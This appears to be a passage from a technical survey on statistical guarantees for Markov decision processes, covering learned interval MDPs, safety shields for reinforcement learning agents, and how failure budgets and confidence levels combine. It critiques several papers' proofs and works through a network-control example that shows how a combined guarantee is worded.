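A simulator can run an MDP only if something picks the actions. In the experiments by Budde and colleagues, modes chose among the available actions at random. In the first network example, direct transmission has an estimated delivery probability of 0.70 and broadcasting 0.78. Choosing between them at random would deliver about 74% of messages, which is neither the best nor the worst value. More runs would only estimate this 74% more precisely. Comparing policies requires runs of each one and a statistical correction for choosing among them, whereas an interval MDP covers all policies at once.

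New properties are less of a problem if the analyst has kept complete records of the runs. The analyst can check the same runs against 1,000 properties chosen in advance, allowing each an error probability of δ/1,000. With 10,000 runs and δ = 0.05, this widens the Hoeffding half-width only from 0.0136 to 0.0230. But a property that the analyst thinks of after looking at the runs needs new data or a correction for all the properties that might have come to mind. With an interval MDP, the analyst can add such properties without either.

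Whole runs are harder to use for estimating results from a different starting state. If only one run in 1,000 passes through that state, 10,000 runs contain about ten examples of what happens afterwards. An analyst with a model can test the state's actions directly and combine the results with existing estimates for the rest of the system. Value iteration then gives bounds for every starting state.

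A known graph also removes the difficulty with unlimited horizons, because it shows which states can't lead to success. The analyst doesn't have to guess when a run is over or wait for complete runs through long loops.

### Learning a model from whole runs

A learned model can sometimes give an estimate as precise as one from sampling whole runs. Bazille, Genest and colleagues (2020), in *Global PAC Bounds for Learning Discrete Time Markov Chains*, study the probability that a system fails before it returns to its starting state. They record rounds that end in a failure or a return, and set each transition's probability in the model to its observed share. They prove that the model's failure probability exactly equals the share of recorded rounds that ended in failure. This is the same cancellation as in the ten-step task, and it occurs even when the rounds contain loops.

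The interval for the share of failed rounds is therefore also an interval for the difference between the model and the real system on this property. The analyst gets a complete model without splitting δ, but the guarantee covers only this one property. Bazille and colleagues use Chen's stopping rule to choose the number of rounds, but Budde and colleagues consider the rule's soundness unproven. Fixing the number in advance avoids this problem.

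Bazille and colleagues also want a single model accurate for every property of computation tree logic (CTL), such as "reach the exit without passing through a danger zone". They assume the graph is known, but small errors in the transition probabilities can still have large effects. Suppose a system leaves its initial state for success or failure with probability 0.001 each and otherwise stays there. The true success probability is 1/2. If the model has 0.0008 for success and 0.0012 for failure, its success probability is 0.4.

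Their bound on this effect depends on how quickly a run settles the question. Let η be the largest total error in the transition probabilities of any one state. Suppose that from every state where the target is still possible but not yet reached, a run leaves this undecided group within ℓ steps with probability at least c. The error in the probability of reaching the target is then less than

ℓ · η / c

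In the example, η = 0.0004, ℓ = 1 and c = 0.002, so the bound is 0.2, twice the actual error. The analyst can compute c from the learned model and keep sampling until the bound is small enough.

No such guarantee is possible for all properties of linear temporal logic at once. Bazille and colleagues prove that, unless the model is exactly right, some formula will have a very different probability in the model than in the real system. A formula can describe arbitrarily long behaviour, so it can magnify any error in a single transition.

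However, the sample sizes for CTL contain a mistake. The bound requires the sum of a state's transition errors to be small, but the proof limits only the largest one. This is harmless with two next states, because the bound is twice as large as necessary, but serious with many. One of the test systems has 200 states, each leading to all 200 with equal probability. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires fewer than 200 visits to each state. The errors for one state typically add up to about 0.8, while the proof needs a sum of at most 0.11. For the property "the next state is one whose probability the model overestimates", the model would be wrong by about 0.4.

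Bazille and colleagues also found that learning a model for all CTL properties took 4.3 to 7 times as many observed steps as learning one for a single failure property, excluding a system with very rare states. The factor was highest for a system with only three states. With a correct sample size, the factor would be considerably larger for the systems with 30 and 200 states.

Wang, Roohi and colleagues (2020), in *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning*, use a different intermediate approach to check whether some policy for an MDP can reach a goal within T steps with a probability above a threshold. They compute an interval for the success probability of each state-action pair with a given number of steps left, rather than for each transition. These intervals build on each other, starting with one step left.

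Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages of the next states' true values, as in the proof by Agarwal, Kakade and Yang. Replacing these unknown values with lower bounds cannot increase an average, so the result remains a valid lower bound. The union bound has to cover every combination of state, action and remaining steps.

The proof works for data collected at fixed sample sizes. But Wang and colleagues recheck the threshold after every round with the same δ, so the proof does not establish their stated confidence of 1 − |A|δ for one-step properties, where |A| is the number of actions.

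## Shields for reinforcement learning and the wording of a combined guarantee

Whole-run sampling certifies one fixed policy, but a reinforcement learning agent keeps changing its policy as it learns. A shield is a component that blocks actions a verifier classifies as too risky. A single analysis of the shield can cover every policy the agent might learn while using it.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two shield designs. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions, while a post-shield replaces an unsafe action after the agent has picked it. Both usually allow an action if the safest behaviour afterwards keeps the probability of an accident below a threshold.

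This rule covers only future risk, so the total risk over a run can exceed the limit. In one of their examples, the probability of an accident within four steps must not exceed 0.1, and a policy may use a risky action B only once. The shield allows B at every step because the agent could always behave safely from then on. If each use of B causes an accident with probability 0.1, a policy that always picks B has an accident within four steps with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34.

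A shield also depends on its model being correct. Two papers from 2026 build shields from learned interval MDPs, so their guarantees have to include the statistical error.

### A shield that keeps track of risk

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a violation budget, which is the probability of breaking the safety rule that it may still use up. It starts at the permitted level p. (The failure budget δ is separate and covers errors in the learned model.) With every action, the agent also assigns a new violation budget to each possible next state. The shield requires two things:

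1. The average of the new budgets, under the least favourable probabilities in the interval MDP, is no larger than the current budget.
2. Each next state gets at least the risk that the safest policy would face there in the worst case.

Suppose a robot has a violation budget of 0.05. An action takes it to a slippery patch with probability at most 0.2, and otherwise to open floor. Under the safest policy, the worst-case accident probability is 0.15 from the patch and 0.01 from the floor. The action needs a budget of at least 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.038, so the shield allows it. The agent can use the remaining 0.012 to raise the floor's budget from 0.01 to 0.025, since 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.05. If the robot then reaches the floor, the shield blocks any action with a worst-case risk of 0.04, because that exceeds the floor's budget, even though it is below the original 0.05.

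Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that follows the shield keeps the total violation probability at or below p, for every model in the interval MDP. To learn the interval MDP, they compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for each transition with error probability τ. With ψ transitions, the true model lies in the interval MDP with probability at least 1 − ψτ, so the safety guarantee holds with the same confidence. The guarantee covers all permitted policies at once, so the agent can train indefinitely without lowering this confidence.

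If the graph is known, ψ is the number of transitions in it. Otherwise, ψ is the number of conceivable transitions, which is the number of states squared, multiplied by the number of actions. One of the test environments is a grid with 225 states and five actions, so it has 253,125 conceivable transitions. Only about 5,600 of these transitions can occur, because an action has at most five outcomes in most states. By Hoeffding's formula, dividing 0.05 among all conceivable transitions requires about 31% more samples than dividing it among only those that can occur.

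An unknown graph needs no separate share here, because the same intervals, together with p_min, show when no next state can be missing.

The experiments used an overall confidence of 95% and between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. The models for the shields had between 225 and 4,950 states, and the required safety probabilities ranged from 0.5 to 0.99. In one Pac-Man game, the full model has up to 2²⁸ arrangements of coins for every position of the player and the ghost. The shield ignores coins because they don't affect safety, so it needs only 4,624 states.

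The robust shields met the required safety probability in every environment where the data were sufficient to build one. Shields that treated the observed shares as exact often fell short with small and medium samples, although their rewards were often high. However, each evaluation used only 15 episodes, and even if all of them were safe, the lower bound on the safety probability would be just 0.82 at 95% confidence. Three repetitions with different random seeds are also too few to test a 95% confidence level, so the evidence for the guarantee comes from the proof.

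With too few samples, the intervals are so wide that no shield exists. An analyst who then collects more data and tries again needs to reserve a share of the failure budget for each attempt.

### A shield from recorded data

In offline reinforcement learning, the analyst has only a fixed set of recorded runs from an old policy. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) assumes that the transition graph is known, gives each transition a Hoeffding interval, and divides an error budget δ_I evenly over the transitions. The shield allows an action if, under the safest policy afterwards, the worst-case probability of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state is above 1 − θ. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ_I, the allowed actions also meet this limit in the true system.

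This shield ignores past risk, as they point out, so a policy can follow it and still fail with a probability well above θ. With θ = 0.2, for example, the shield might always allow an action with a 10% risk, and a policy that takes this action ten times fails with probability 0.65. The analyst can bound the final policy's failure probability by computing its worst case on the same interval MDP. This needs no additional budget.

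The intervals also differ slightly from those the proof needs. Hoeffding's inequality applies to an interval centred on the observed share, but Galesloot and colleagues centre theirs on an estimate that includes some imaginary earlier observations. With their settings for randomly generated models, if an action led to the same one of four next states in all 16 tries, the estimated probability of that state is 0.625 instead of 1. The margin at that sample size is about 0.55, so the interval still reaches 1, but the theorem doesn't cover this centring in general.

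They tested the method on four benchmarks with 26 to about 118,000 states, repeating each experiment 1,000 times with δ_I = 0.1. Shielding helped most when data were scarce. On the largest benchmark, another Pac-Man game, at every data size the average of the worst ten shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs.

If no action meets the threshold, the shield allows the safest action and any others within a small distance κ of it. The theorem doesn't cover this fallback. In this Pac-Man game θ is only 0.01, and an action that can lead directly to a ghost needs about 80,000 tries before its Hoeffding margin is that small. The good results therefore come partly from the fallback.

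### Whether the safety and improvement budgets add up

The new policy should also achieve a higher return than the old one. Galesloot and colleagues use a method from Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, which changes the old policy only for state-action pairs that occur more than N times in the data. With probability at least 1 − δ_ρ, the new policy's return is at most a slack ζ below the old policy's.

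If both guarantees hold separately, then by the union bound, both hold together with probability at least 1 − δ_I − δ_ρ. If δ_I and δ_ρ are both 0.1, the joint confidence would be 80%. Galesloot and colleagues don't state such a joint theorem, and there are two obstacles to one.

First, the method compares the new policy with a shielded version of the old policy, and this comparison can invalidate the improvement guarantee. Suppose the initial state offers two actions, *left* and *right*, and the data contain enough tries of both to make the slack negligible. *Right* always earns 0.8. *Left* leads to a junction where the old policy almost always takes a dangerous action, which the shield blocks. The only other action there is safe, earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, and occurs three times in the data.

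The shielded old policy now always takes this rare action at the junction. With probability 1/8, all three tries earned 1, so the algorithm estimates the value of *left* as 1 and always chooses it. But *left* earns 0.5 on average, and the new policy is worse than a shielded old policy that sometimes goes right. Without the shield, the rare action would hardly matter, because the old policy, which produced the data, seldom takes it.

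Second, the slack is far too large at the values of N in the experiments, which were 3 and 7. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, give its main term as

4·V_max/(1 − γ) · √( (2/N) · ln(2·S·A·2^S/δ_ρ) )

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, γ is the discount factor and V_max is the largest possible size of a policy's value. For the benchmark with 64 states and four actions, γ = 0.95, N = 3 and δ_ρ = 0.1 give 475·V_max. Two policies can never differ by more than 2·V_max, so the guarantee says nothing. The main term falls below 2·V_max only when N is about 169,000.

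A simpler solution is to compute the new policy's lowest reward and the old policy's highest reward over all models in the interval MDP. If the new policy's lowest reward is higher, the new policy is better whenever the intervals are correct. Safety and improvement then hold together with confidence 1 − δ_I, and the comparison can use the old policy without its shield. This test may need a lot of data, but a positive result is always meaningful.

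### Updating a shield during training

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) recompute the shield while the agent learns, by default every 1,000 episodes. One of their estimators uses Hoeffding intervals with a total δ of 0.1 and applies that full δ again at each update. A training run of 10,000 episodes has nine updates with data, so each should get 0.1/9 if the guarantee is to cover all of them. With 1,000 transitions, keeping the intervals the same width would then take about 22% more tries.

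Brorholt and colleagues focus on experiments and don't claim an overall confidence level. Their default estimator, the linearly updating interval, has no confidence level. The agent also ignores the shield in 5% of its training steps to explore, so over 100 steps it almost certainly ignores the shield at least once.

The shields allowed a risk of 5% over the next 100 steps. In an aircraft-avoidance task, where the shield mostly used its fallback rule, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. In another task, where the agent chose between a safe road and a riskier, more rewarding one, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes when the shield looked ahead 75 steps or fewer. It was never unsafe when the shield looked ahead 100 steps. A safety figure should therefore include its time horizon.

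### A budget for one shield

Suppose an agent controls the traffic in a computer network, and an engineer wants a shield that keeps the probability of an outage within 1,000 steps at or below 0.02. The shield tracks past risk. The model has 100 states with three actions each, giving 300 state-action pairs. The engineer can try any pair directly on a laboratory copy of the network and knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.01.

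The final policy should also clear traffic peaks within a minute. The model doesn't include timing, so the engineer will test this on complete runs. The total failure budget is 0.05.

| Purpose | Data | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the graph | 1,553 tries of each pair | 0.005 |
| Transition intervals, first check | 10,000 new tries of each pair | 0.020 |
| Three possible later checks, 0.005 each | 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000 tries of each pair | 0.015 |
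| Clearing traffic peaks | 2,000 new runs of the final policy | 0.010 |
| Total | | 0.050 |

A pair has at most 100 next states, so the first share covers 30,000 possible transitions. After 1,553 tries, the probability of having missed a given one is at most 0.005/30,000. If the engineer finds 900 transitions, each interval at the first check gets 0.020/900, or about 0.00002. The intervals use new data, so this split doesn't depend on the outcomes used to compute them.

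The engineer stops at the first check that produces a suitable shield, but can't reclaim the unused shares, because the data determined when to stop. Training the agent needs no share, and neither would checking a second property on the interval MDP.

The shares can be added even though the steps depend on each other. For example, the final policy depends on all the earlier data, but whichever policy results, the bound computed from its 2,000 new runs is wrong with probability at most 0.01. If 1,900 of these runs clear the peak in time, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson lower bound is 0.93, rounded down.

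### Stating the result

The engineer could report:

"We found that an outage occurs within 1,000 steps with probability at most 0.02 under every policy the shield allows, and that the final policy clears a traffic peak in time with probability at least 0.93. Both bounds assume that the next state depends only on the current state and action, that the laboratory behaves like the real network, that its probabilities don't change, and that no possible transition has a probability below 0.01. Under these assumptions, our procedure gets one or both bounds wrong with probability at most 5%. It used preset numbers of laboratory tries for every state-action pair, up to four scheduled checks, and 2,000 new runs of the final policy."

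Every part of the sentence matters. For example, if the laboratory differs from the real network, the bounds could be wrong at any confidence level.

Kueffner and colleagues distinguish three ways of gathering data: trying any pair directly, simulating runs from the initial state, and receiving a fixed data set. The engineer's intervals require a preset number of tries for every pair, and only the first way guarantees this.

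Shorter versions are often wrong:

- *"The network avoids an outage with probability 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931."* The confidence level is not part of the network's behaviour. This network avoids an outage with probability at least 0.98 if the bound is correct, and possibly much less than 0.931 if it is wrong.
- *"There is a 95% chance that this network is safe."* This network either meets the limit or doesn't. If no policy can keep the outage probability at or below 0.02, every shield the procedure produces for it is wrong, even though the procedure rarely produces one. A probability for this particular network requires a prior.
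- *"The shield has a confidence of 99.998%."* This is the level of one transition interval at the first check. All 900 intervals together have a guaranteed confidence of only 98% at that check, before counting the graph and the later checks.
- *"We are 95% confident in each of the two bounds, so we are 95% confident in both."* Two separate 95% statements are guaranteed to hold together only with 90% confidence. The engineer gets 95% because the outage bound has a confidence of 96% and the bound on clearing peaks has 99%. Two 95% bounds do hold jointly with 95% confidence if both follow from the same set of intervals.

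### When a single figure is legitimate

Before collecting any data, the engineer can ask how likely it is that the whole project ends with an outage in the first 1,000 steps of use. This probability averages over all the data sets that the tests might produce, so it can combine both kinds of risk. If the outage bound is correct, an outage has probability at most p. If it is wrong, which happens with probability at most δ, the worst case is a certain outage. Therefore

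P(outage) ≤ (1 − δ)·p + δ ≤ p + δ

The share for clearing traffic peaks doesn't affect the outage bound, so δ is 0.04 here. With p = 0.02, the probability of an outage is at most 0.06. Multiplying is also valid for this question. Since 0.96 × 0.98 is about 0.941, the probability of no outage is at least 0.94.

The average includes data sets that produce no shield, and in those cases the engineer doesn't deploy the agent. If only one data set in ten produces a shield, up to 40% of the shields could be wrong without exceeding the 4% limit. The figure of 0.06 therefore doesn't apply to the shields that reach customers.

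It can also mislead an operator who installs the same shield in 1,000 identical networks. If the shield is correct, about 20 or fewer should have an outage in their first 1,000 steps, but if it is wrong, hundreds might. An average of at most 60 describes neither case, so this operator needs to know p and δ separately.

An engineer who needs a single figure can make δ much smaller than p. Dividing the shares for the graph and all the checks by 100 lowers the limit from 0.06 to 0.0204, and keeping the intervals at the first check as narrow as before takes only about 40% more tries.
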